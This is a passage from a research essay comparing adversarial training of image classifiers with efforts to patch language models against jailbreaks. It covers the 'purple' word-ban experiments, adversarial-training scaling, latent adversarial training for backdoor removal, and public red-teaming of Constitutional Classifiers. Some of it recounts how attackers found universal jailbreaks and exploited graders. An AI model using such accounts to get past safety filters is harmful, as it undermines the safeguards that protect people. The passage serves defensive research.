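Fort focused mainly on a simpler way to produce invalid images. Researchers testing a defence he had helped invent ran their attack in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the altered image from the previous round. Each round stayed within the limit of 8/255, but the total change could reach 160/255. The researchers acknowledged the error after Fort measured it.

Other work asks whether people or programs can detect the changes. This differs from asking whether people misread the image, because a viewer may notice that a picture of a cat has been altered and still see a cat. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are easy to detect. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey that asked people which bird photographs an attack had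 altered.

### A larger comparison of people and robust networks

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to search for pictures that two robust ImageNet networks classified differently. One network might confidently classify a picture as a lion, for example, and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures, which gave 10,080 judgments in total.

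People mostly agreed with one another. The other raters' majority answer predicted one person's answer about 86% of the time, whereas the four networks used to make the pictures matched people only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The networks' average had to be close to 50%, because two of them gave opposite answers on every picture and only one could match any given person. The result therefore shows only that none of the four matched people clearly better than the others.

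The fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. Their answers matched those of individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not match people's answers more often.

The pictures had no norm limit, so Reznik and colleagues cannot say how many benchmark images are invalid. But their results suggest that a network can do well within a norm limit without learning where people place the boundary between classes.

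### When the answer should have changed

If an allowed change can turn one object into another, a network can also fail by being too stable. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this opposite error. Let f(x) be the network's label for an image and O(x) the label people give it. The network is too stable if, for some allowed change δ,

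$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad\text{but}\quad O(x+\delta) \neq O(x).$$

The standard test cannot detect this error, because it keeps the original label and counts the network's unchanged answer as correct.

Tramèr and colleagues tried to alter handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset so that people would also misread them. Each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is enough to turn black and white into two shades of grey. For each of 100 digits, a program looked for the most similar digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to guide the changes. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled samples of the altered images. At least 70% of the raters agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones.

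The researchers then tested a network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% at the same limit on these images. It gave 96% of the automated images their original label, but matched the human label on 63%. On the handmade images, it matched the human label 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but for many of these images it guaranteed a label that people now considered wrong.

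Training against perturbations made this error more common. Among the automatically generated images that changed people's answers at a perturbation limit of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new human label on 33%, while a network trained with PGD at that limit agreed on none.

A limit of 0.4 is nearly 13 times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so these percentages are a poor guide to the size of the problem on that dataset. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, and the 727 invalid images suggest that the problem starts at or below 8/255. It may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that, after the kind of PGD attack used in training, looked to people like a horse, a dog or a mixture of the two. Adversarial training would still teach the network to call it a horse.

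The opposite error also complicates the claim by Bartoldson and colleagues that perfect robustness is impossible. If any two images with different labels differ by more than twice the limit, the cubes of allowed changes around them never overlap, so a classifier could give every image in a cube the same label. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured these distances and concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic". According to *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the distances on various image datasets were large enough for the usual limits.

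A network could therefore get a perfect score in principle, but only by labeling some altered images differently from people, for example by answering "horse" for a picture that people take for a dog.

### A stand-in for changes that do not matter

Image researchers used the ℓ∞ limit as a stand-in for changes that do not matter to people. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect replacement would be very hard to build. A measure of distance that matched human judgment would have to satisfy

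$$\mathrm{dist}(x, x_1) < \mathrm{dist}(x, x_2) \quad\text{whenever}\quad O(x) = O(x_1) \neq O(x_2),$$

so that every picture of a cat is closer to every other picture of a cat than to any picture of a dog. Anyone who had such a measure could label a new picture by finding the nearest labelled example, and would always be right. Building the measure is therefore as hard as solving the whole recognition problem.

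This weakens the best-case argument, because even a network that saw images as people do would have failed on some of them. Anyone citing the best network's 26% failure rate to support the argument should subtract about seven points for images that no longer fit their labels. The remaining 1,902 images are better evidence for the argument than the original 2,629, because human judgment matched the rule on them.

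The argument's first premise is that norm-bounded perturbations are fully specified. The invalid images show that this is true of the inequality but not of its goal, which is to capture "changes that do not matter." This also supports the argument, because if researchers could not define such changes exactly for 32 by 32 pixel images, developers are unlikely to find an exact rule for "harmful" that covers every conversation. The image rule was still useful, since it was wrong for only about 7% of the test images. A flawed rule for chatbots might be useful too, but its errors could be more frequent or more serious.

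Correcting the rule also makes patching take more work. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that a network can become fairly robust to both kinds of error if it trains on them at the same time rather than one after the other. But the algorithm earlier researchers had used to generate invariance-based examples labeled some of them incorrectly, so the study relied on labels from people. Adversarial training is much slower if people have to decide which changes matter.

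## Perturbations the classifier was not trained against

Iterative patching can succeed only if training against known failures also protects against failures that nobody has found. Adversarial training does this inside its own perturbation set, since the best networks withstand attacks on most images they have never seen. But an attacker can go outside this set by using a larger bound, a different norm, or a change such as a rotation that no norm describes well. Networks keep some of their protection against such attacks, and usually keep more when the new attack resembles those used in training.

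### Larger limits and other norms

The smallest change from the perturbations used in training is to keep the same norm and raise the limit. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a small CIFAR-10 network at each of five ℓ∞ limits and attacked every version at all five limits with 20 steps of PGD. The table gives each version's accuracy in per cent.

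| Limit in training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 86.80 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |

Hou and Liu conclude that robustness learned at one limit "generalizes poorly" to others, which seems too harsh. Against attacks at 8/255, the network trained at 4/255 is only six or seven points less accurate than the one trained at 8/255. Training at 8/255 protects against attacks at 4/255 as well as training at 4/255 does, but it lowers clean accuracy by 11 points.

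To avoid that tradeoff, Hou and Liu built a network that takes the expected limit as an extra input and rescales its internal signals accordingly. With the correct limit supplied, it scored 93.85% on unaltered images and 45.16% at 8/255. In practice, though, the defender doesn't know the attacker's limit. When Hou and Liu set the input to zero, meaning no attack, and then attacked the network at 8/255, its accuracy was 11.68%. Fixing the input at 8/255 restored the 45.16% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 87.44%, still slightly better than ordinary adversarial training.

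They also tried adversarial training on a news classifier that an attacker could fool by substituting words. Training against mild substitutions did not improve accuracy under the most drastic ones (7.0%, compared with 7.9% without adversarial training). Training against the drastic ones raised it to only 23.3%.

Changing the norm can do more damage than raising the limit. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so an ℓ1 attacker can alter a few pixel values drastically, whereas an ℓ∞ attacker alters all of them slightly. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used CIFAR-10 limits of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 2000/255 for ℓ1. The ℓ1 limit is enough to turn nearly eight of an image's 3,072 values from 0 to full brightness. A network trained on ℓ∞ attacks withstood them on 71.0% of test images, but only on 16.4% when the attacker could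 pick either norm for each image. A network trained on ℓ1 attacks withstood that same attacker on 53.1%, so protection may carry over much better from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ than from ℓ∞ to ℓ1.

On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh traced the failure to the first layer of the ℓ∞-trained network, which had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold near the ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Most pixels in these handwritten digits are black, so the threshold removes most of what an ℓ∞ attacker can do. But an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a single pixel far above it. PGD failed to find this weakness because pixel values below the threshold don't affect the output, so their gradient is zero. Gradient-free attacks broke the network easily.

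### When two protections conflict

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that for some problems no classifier can resist perturbations in both norms. In their example, the correct label y is +1 or −1, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature usually equals y. Each weak feature is a random number with mean yη and variance 1, where η is a constant divided by √d. One weak feature alone is almost useless for predicting y, but the sum of all d predicts it well.

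An ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 2η can shift every weak feature until its mean is −yη, but can hardly move the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a total of 2 can flip the strong feature, but has too little to spend on the weak ones. Now suppose that the strong feature of an input points to +1 and its weak features point to −1. It could be a +1 input after an ℓ∞ attack or a −1 input after an ℓ1 attack. The two attacks produce exactly the same distribution of inputs, so any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other. If R is a classifier's error rate under attack, then for every classifier f

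$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[R(f;S_\infty) + R(f;S_1)\right] \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2},$$

which is no better than guessing. They proved a slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ changes and rotations. Both proofs concern an artificial problem, and Tramèr and Boneh caution that simple distributions like this one need not be evidence about real data. People can usually read a photograph after either kind of change, so for photographs the conflict probably lies in what networks learn, and a better network might escape it.

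### Rotations, masks and artificial snow

Shifting an image by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but can change many pixel values by more than any usual limit. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker rotate CIFAR-10 images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to three pixels. A network trained on ℓ∞ attacks withstood both these changes and ℓ∞ noise on only 8.7% of images. A network trained on rotations and shifts withstood them on more than 80% of images, but ℓ∞ attacks fooled it on every image.

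Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the hue and saturation of images, but not their brightness, cut a network's CIFAR-10 accuracy to below 10%. For their own experiment, they retrained ImageNet networks on images, half of which had a faint geometric mask over them. This also protected the networks against masks with other shapes, but not against masks in other colours. Six people shown heavily masked images still named the object correctly more than 93% of the time.

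Networks classify altered images more accurately when nobody has searched for the worst version of the alteration. CIFAR-10-C is a set of test images with corruptions such as altered brightness or frosted-glass blur, added without regard to the network being tested. *Generalist++* (2025) reports 75.20% accuracy for ordinary adversarial training at the most severe level of corruption, and 77.76% for its own method.

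ImageNet-UA is a benchmark of attacks that search for the worst case but lie outside the usual norms. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced it with six attacks: ℓ1 noise, warping, fog, snow, striped patterns, and changes to the compressed form of a JPEG image. Developers may not train on any of the six. For an attack A at six strengths ε₁ to ε₆, the score is

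$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack, and ATA is the best accuracy that Kang and colleagues reached by training directly on that attack. A score of 100 means that training on something else worked as well as training on the attack.

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, an ordinary network averaged 14.0 across the six attacks. The best network trained on ℓ∞ attacks averaged 42.3, and the best trained on ℓ2 attacks averaged 50.7. Training on one simple norm thus gave about half the accuracy of a separate defence against each attack, so it transferred substantially even to changes as unlike ℓ2 noise as snow and warping. Fog was the only attack against which ℓ2 training did not improve accuracy.

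Training against larger ℓ∞ perturbations eventually made the classifier less robust to unforeseen attacks. When Kang and colleagues raised the training limit from 4/255 to 32/255, the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average for unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. The decline started only above 8/255, twice the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. Lower clean accuracy can't fully explain it, since the network trained at the largest ℓ2 limit had even lower clean accuracy and still averaged 50.5.

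### Newer networks on unforeseen attacks

In a later revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark around eight attacks on the full ImageNet dataset. The new score is a network's plain average accuracy across the eight attacks, at a strength that left the objects recognisable to human viewers in a study. The table gives some results in per cent, with separate columns for two of the attacks. The kaleidoscope attack lays coloured polygons over the picture.

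| Network and training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | Eight unforeseen attacks | JPEG | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ attacks | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 attacks | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 0.3 |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ attacks | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 52.6 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 16.1 |
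| DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 46.2 |

(Another table in the paper gives DINOv2 a higher ℓ∞ score, 27.7%, but that may be a misplaced entry.)

Adversarial training helped every ResNet-50 against attacks not used in training, but unevenly. The ViT-base network classified more than half of the images correctly under the JPEG attack, which resembles small pixel noise, but only 8.1% under the kaleidoscope attack.

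The last two rows are more surprising, because neither network had trained on any attack, yet both beat the adversarially trained ResNet-50s on the unforeseen attacks, and DINOv2 had the highest average of all. General progress in image recognition has done little for robustness to small perturbations, but it seems to have helped here. This gives critics of the best-case argument some support, because a more capable model may handle many odd inputs without a patch for each. The support is limited, since even DINOv2 misclassified nearly three quarters of the attacked images.

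### Training against more than one kind of change

The obvious response is to train against several kinds of attack at once. Tramèr and Boneh applied each kind to every training image and trained on the version that raised the loss most. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network correctly classified 61.1% of images when the attacker could use either ℓ∞ or ℓ1 perturbations. Networks trained on a single norm scored 71.0% (ℓ∞) and 66.2% (ℓ1) against that norm. A network trained on both ℓ∞ noise and rotations scored 65.7% when the attacker could use either.

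Adding a kind of attack to training therefore improved accuracy against that kind, to 65.7% from 8.7% for the network trained on ℓ∞ alone. The error rate was usually five to ten percentage points higher than that of a network trained on a single kind of attack. The networks also classified every attacked training image correctly, so they may have memorised much of what they learned. Results were worse on MNIST, where a network trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together again learned to mask its gradients. Its accuracy was about 50% once the test included attacks that didn't need gradients.

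*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) presents another way to train on several norms. One reason it gives for why its results differ from those of Tramèr and Boneh is that one of the tests used a larger set of attacks. Comparisons between such methods are only as reliable as the attacks used to test each method.

Adding a second norm to training barely improved robustness to unforeseen attacks. Kang and colleagues trained networks on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together, which took twice as much compute as training on ℓ2 alone. The average score against unforeseen attacks rose from 50.7 to 50.8 with almost the same clean accuracy, and reached 50.9 at stronger settings that cut clean accuracy from 76.8% to 68.4%. ℓ2 training probably already provided most of the robustness that ℓ∞ training could add.

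Kaufmann and colleagues report a much larger gain on CIFAR-10 for a method that learns which noise to train on to resist several norms. It scored 51.1% against unforeseen attacks, compared with 21.4% for what they call the best single-norm baseline. But they also list a single-norm network that scored 45.8%, so the advantage may be nearer five points.

Perceptual adversarial training replaces the norm with an estimate of how different two images look to a person. The estimate compares the signals that the two images produce inside an image classifier, and the attacker may make any change that keeps this difference small. In principle, this covers rotations, colour shifts and many other changes without anyone having to list them. In tests by Kaufmann and colleagues on 100 ImageNet classes, the method raised accuracy under unforeseen attacks from 22.6% to 26.2%. Adding a penalty on variation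 in the network's high-level signals raised it to 29.5%. The gains are modest for a method designed to cover nearly every change that people overlook, perhaps because the network that produces the estimate has weaknesses of its own.

The easiest improvement came from PixMix, which varies the training images without attacking the network. It did little alone, but combined with ℓ∞ training at 8/255 it raised accuracy under unforeseen attacks on CIFAR-10 from 41.4% to 47.4%, and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. Synthetic images also seem to help. A network trained on 50 million of them at a limit of 4/255 scored 51.5%, compared with 41.5% for one trained on the original images at 8/255. More varied data can therefore broaden protection without reducing clean accuracy.

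Another option is purification, which means cleaning an image before classifying it. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* claims an average robust accuracy 26.45% higher than the best adversarially trained network in a comparison meant to test generalisation to unseen attacks. The claim needs an independent check, because many defences of other kinds have failed under adapted attacks. Purifiers can also transfer poorly between datasets. The same paper describes a sharp drop in accuracy when a purifier that relied on a generative model of CIFAR-10 was used to clean CIFAR-100 images.

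### Attackers who have no need to be subtle

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the usual test of defences has little to do with security. More than fifty papers on defences assumed that an attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. The researchers looked for a real system whose attackers would face these limits and found no compelling example.

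Gilmer and colleagues describe attackers with much more freedom than a norm bound allows. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the video or film it off a television, since viewers don't mind as long as they can follow the fight. A spammer can compose an image from scratch and only needs the advertisement to be readable. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A car has to cope with missing signs anyway, so Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should accept a less accurate sign detector in return for robustness to invisible changes.

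A defender of the usual test can reply that robustness to small perturbations is necessary even if it isn't sufficient, because an attacker with more options can still use small perturbations. Gilmer and colleagues accept this argument, writing that a more powerful adversary "can always mimic a weaker one".

The reply is sound for an attacker who can set pixel values exactly and has some way to search for the right ones. It does not cover the person beside the stop sign, who cannot control individual pixels in the car's camera. Against attackers like that, robustness to small perturbations is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. ConvNeXt-V2-large, for example, has none and still resists some other attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues found that robustness to small perturbations and robustness to other attacks tend to go together, so work on small perturbations is probably not wasted against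 these attackers.

The critique makes the image record used in the best-case argument look optimistic. The 26% failure rate on CIFAR-10 is for an attacker who stays within the norm bound, and most of the attackers Gilmer and colleagues describe would not.

### Extending the list one family at a time

A developer who patches one family of failures after another can expect real protection against each patched family and partial protection against similar ones. The experiments with images also suggest that adding families gets harder as the list grows. Tramèr and Boneh point out that the computation their training requires grows in proportion to the number of attack types, and adding a type can reduce accuracy against the others.

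Attackers can also combine families. Tramèr and Boneh tested this on the network they had trained on both ℓ∞ noise and rotations. Their attacker mixed a rotation with noise, each weaker than in training, for example half the allowed amount of each. Robust accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. A developer who wanted to train on every mixture would soon have far more mixtures than families, since eight families already form 28 pairs.

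The choice of perturbation families seems to matter more than their number. Adding a second norm to ℓ2 training gave almost no benefit, while more varied training images improved accuracy against attacks the classifier had not been trained on. If patching language models works the same way, a developer would gain more from varied training data than from a long series of similar patches, but still couldn't tell from the list of patches which failures remained.

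## Language models trained against a fully specified failure

Language models may be hard to patch because nobody can define their failures exactly, or for some reason that would remain even with an exact definition. Comparing chatbots with image classifiers can't show which explanation is right, because the two differ in many other ways. Some researchers have therefore trained language models against failures that a program can check, or that a developer has at least described in detail. If this training works, that would suggest vague definitions are the main obstacle, and if it doesn't, that would be direct evidence that language models are hard to patch, without relying on results from images.

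### A ban on one word

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) define an answer as unsafe if it contains "purple" or "Purple", and safe otherwise. They divide any defence into a definition of unsafe output and a mechanism that enforces it. With a real harm, the developer's definition rarely matches the truly unsafe outputs, so an attacker can look for harmful answers that the definition misses. The "purple" definition matches the unsafe outputs exactly, so any failure comes from enforcement.

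If D* is the set of unsafe answers and M(x) is the model's answer to a prompt x, the defence success rate against an attack A is

$$\mathrm{DSR}(A) = \Pr_{x\sim A}\left[M(x)\notin D^{*}\right].$$

Like robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the success rate against any one attack is an upper estimate.

Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions that invite the word "purple", such as what colour red and blue make when mixed, and kept 285 of them for the final test. Without a defence, three chatbots with about 7 billion weights each avoided the word on only 11% to 15% of the test questions. The researchers then trained the chatbots further on pairs of answers, one with the word and one without, to make the answer without it more likely. After this training, all three avoided the word on every test question, but under the automated attack that Zou, Wang and colleagues published in 2023,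 they avoided it at most 3.5% of the time.

Kim and colleagues next added adversarial training and, separately, three ways of screening or changing the prompt. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the chatbots avoided the word, as a range across the three.

| Defence added to the first training | Attack made without regard to the defence | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
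| Adversarial training | 100 | 0.0 to 8.7 |
| Paraphrasing the question | 99.6 to 100 | 10.2 to 37.5 |
| Showing the model example refusals | 0.0 to 100 | 0.0 to 6.7 |
| Rejecting improbable text | 100 | 0.0 to 24.2 |

Llama-2-chat, one of the adversarially trained chatbots, at first seemed to resist the adapted attack too, and failed only after the researchers changed how they ran the search. The earlier test had been too weak to expose the failure, as had also happened with image defences.

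The chatbots had learned to avoid one word in ordinary conversation, but not on every input. The definition doesn't explain these failures, because it fully specified what counted as one. Kim and colleagues doubt that the same methods could enforce a more complicated rule.

Their experiment is a weak test of iterative patching, though, because it had only one round of adversarial training. They trained on ten successful attacks and then stopped, a mistake that the PGD loop avoids with images. Even so, each repair made attacks harder. Automated search took 100 steps to break one chatbot when it was undefended, about 500 after the first training and 2,300 after adversarial training.

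One defence, a program that blocks any answer containing "purple" before the user sees it, worked perfectly. No such filter exists for an image classifier, because checking a label requires recognising the picture. An exact definition therefore makes a failure easy to prevent only if a program can check the output against it without solving the original task.

A filter also has every flaw of the definition it enforces. A rule against the word "purple" allows the French word for it, but a translated bomb recipe would be as dangerous as the original. Kim and colleagues showed how much the definition matters by using the scoring programs of two safety benchmarks as filters. DecodingTrust's program cut measured toxicity from between 32% and 92% to zero, but only because the benchmark measures toxicity with the same program. HarmBench's program rejected 64.3% of a chatbot's answers on an ordinary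 reading test.

### Repeating the attack after every repair

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested adversarial training more fairly. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. In most tasks, the model chose between two labels, so a program could score the result. Two tasks, checking whether two passwords matched and picking the longer of two words, had exact rules. The others included spotting spam and judging whether a film review was positive. The attacker added a short string of text to each input, and an attack succeeded if it turned a right answer into a wrong one.

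Larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the same attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. Larger models were also no more robust at comparing word lengths, even though that task has a very clear rule.

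Adversarial training helped far more. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. When drawing from the pool, they favoured recent attacks and those that had raised the loss most. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

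Those results are better than the results for images. By the same measure, attacks succeed on about 21% of the CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson's network labels correctly. Critics of the best-case argument can fairly cite this difference, but the text attacker controlled much less of the input. Ten added tokens carry fewer than 200 bits, a small fraction of what a pixel attacker controls. They also leave the original message intact, so a model may be able to learn to ignore them. An image attacker can alter every pixel the classifier relies on.

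The success rates also depend on how long the attacker searches. Howe and colleagues therefore asked how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time on the spam task after a given amount of adversarial training. If the relationship is a straight line on logarithmic scales, it has the form

$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}.$$

If the slope s were 1, doubling the defender's computation would force the attacker to double theirs. The slope was below 1 at every model size, so the attacker could keep up by increasing their computation by a smaller factor. With a slope of 0.5, for example, quadrupling the computation used for training would only double the computation needed for an attack. The image scaling laws also show diminishing returns, but they measure accuracy rather than the attacker's computation.

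For any given amount of adversarial training, larger models took more computation to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computation than defending it. This hopeful extrapolation comes from models that are small by current standards, and a better attack would need less computation at every model size. Larger models also needed fewer attacked examples but more total computation to reach the same robustness.

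Protection carried over to some attacks outside the training set. Models trained against a gradient-based attack also resisted a weaker one that did not need gradients. When the researchers moved the added text from the end of the message to nine tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably withstood the text at the beginning, though the researchers ran that test only once because of its cost. Even though failure was exactly defined, the defence the models learned depended partly on where the attack appeared. Image networks show a similar weakness when an attacker uses a different norm.

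Howe and colleagues note that their text attack is an inefficient way to generate training examples. They think the defender's slope might improve with attacks on a model's internal activations, which take less compute.

### Norm-bounded changes inside the model

An attacker can't change text in arbitrarily small steps. Inside the model, however, every token becomes a long list of numbers, which each layer transforms in turn. A program can change these numbers by tiny amounts and follow a gradient, as PGD does with pixels. Latent adversarial training uses such changes during training to push a model towards bad behaviour, and adjusts the weights until the model behaves well despite them. As with images, the set of perturbations is norm-bounded and searching it takes little compute.

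An early version, in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), pushed the model away from the right answer in any direction. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, pushed it towards a particular bad answer. Let f be the part of the model that turns a prompt x into internal signals, and g the part that turns those signals into an answer. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which implements the method again, writes the goal as

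$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2<\varepsilon}\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)-L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big).$$

Here y is a refusal and ỹ a harmful answer to the same request. The loss L for an answer is low when the model is likely to give it. The attacker picks the change δ that makes the refusal unlikely and the harmful answer likely, and training adjusts the weights θ to reverse this. The 2026 version sets ε at 6.0 and finds δ with 16 steps of PGD.

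Sheshadri and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 against six kinds of attack. The averages below give each attack equal weight.

| Training | Average attack success | Most successful attack | General knowledge test | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.6% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 100% |
| Refusal training | 6.0% | 14.3% | 63.9% | 100% |
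| Refusal training with internal attacks | 1.8% | 6.8% | 61.3% | 99.8% |

The last version lowered the knowledge test score by about two and a half points and barely increased refusals of harmless requests. It combined latent adversarial training with a simpler method that perturbs only the numbers representing the input tokens. The simpler method was not tested separately on Llama 3, so the table cannot show how much each method contributed.

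The saving in computation is clearer. On an older Llama model, the combined method matched or beat adversarial training on text attacks on all but one measure, and used over 700 times fewer passes through the network.

Sheshadri and colleagues also used the method to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The developer knows the unwanted behaviour but not the trigger, and so has no obvious input to train on. An attack on the model's internal signals can produce the behaviour without the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the method removed backdoors more effectively than standard training, whereas an earlier team had found that ordinary adversarial training could strengthen a backdoor.

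The true attack success rates may be lower than reported, because the program that graded the answers sometimes counted harmless ones as successes, possibly more than half the time in some cases. But the researchers also found working jailbreaks by hand, so the automated attacks had missed some failures.

The perturbation set is also only a stand-in for the attacks that a developer wants to stop, even though it is exactly defined. A pixel limit of 8/255 at least corresponds to a change that people mostly ignore, but nobody knows which prompts would shift a model's internal signals by less than 6.0. Sheshadri and colleagues chose their limits by trying several. Some allowed changes may match no possible prompt, and some real prompts may cause changes larger than the limit.

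Later researchers have applied the same idea to different attacks. For example, *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) trains the model while suppressing the internal features linked to refusal, so that it learns to refuse without depending on them.

### Written rules and trained filters

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots, has tried rules that are broader than a banned word but narrower than a general ban on harm. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of rules, called a constitution, for what a chatbot may and may not explain in one dangerous field. The rules on chemical weapons allow high-school chemistry and forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model used the rules to write example requests and answers, and the researchers translated and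 reworded these to produce more. They then trained one filter for requests and another for answers. The answer filter scores an answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway through.

This resembles the filter that solved the "purple" problem, except that a neural network makes the judgement. An attacker can therefore look for mistakes in the filter as well as gaps in the rules.

The filters still protected the chatbot much better than its safety training did. On a sample of prompts from human attackers, a model without safety training gave harmful answers about 16% of the time, and safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the request filter reduced it to 2%, and using both filters reduced it to 0.5%. Filters also improved with larger models and more training data.

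In a separate test with automatically generated attacks, an improved version of the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Claude refused 0.38 percentage points more ordinary conversations with these filters than without them, a difference that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. Running the filters required 23.7% more computation.

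Human testing concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are single attack methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on ten set questions. About 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. None found a method that got the prototype to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for practical use.

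For each of the ten questions, at least four reports contained an answer with at least half the full detail, so the prototype would have failed on all ten by the worst-case standard of the image benchmark. Sharma and colleagues think that many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because the best attackers mostly exploited the grading and not the filters. Attackers facing a banned word could succeed only by defeating its enforcement, but here they could also exploit an imperfect definition of a harmful answer.

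In February 2025, Anthropic opened a more practical version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, for about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A program told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which is help a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have repaired them.

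### What further testing found

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this generation of filters again and found four universal jailbreaks. The systems were not identical across the three tests, but the counts of zero, one and four suggest that the early results overstated the filters' robustness.

The older filters judged requests and answers separately, so they could miss harm that was visible only when the two appeared together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer alongside its request. To save computation, they then had a small classifier screen all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a better one. In the final system, the first screening is done by a probe, a simple formula applied to the chatbot's internal signals. In the table, a serious attack is one that got more than five of the eight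 target questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

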